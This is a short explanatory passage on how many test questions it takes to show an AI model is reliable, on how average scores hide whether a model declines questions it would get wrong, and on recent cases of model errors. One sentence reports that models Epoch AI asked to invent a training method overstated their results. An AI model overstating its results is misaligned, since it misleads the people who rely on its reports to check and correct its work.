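Showing that a model is reliable takes many questions too. To be 95% confident that its error rate is below 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 correct answers in a row on randomly chosen questions. A perfect score on 360 questions, the size of Corrêa's planning test, would show only that the error rate was probably below 0.8%.

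An average score also doesn't show whether a model declines to answer questions it would get wrong. A model can therefore become more capable without becoming easier to trust. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and declines the other 20, while another answers 85 correctly and gets 15 wrong. The second scores higher, but its users must check every answer to find the 15 mistakes.

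Current models still make this kind of mistake. Gemini 3.1 Pro's failed plans were hard to tell from valid ones, the models that Epoch AI asked to invent a training method overstated their results, and OpenAI withdrew or repaired about one in 22 of its early October proofs. All three examples come from difficult work, so they are weak evidence of the error rate on everyday questions. They do show that a system can solve problems that experts could not solve and still need a person or program to check its answers.
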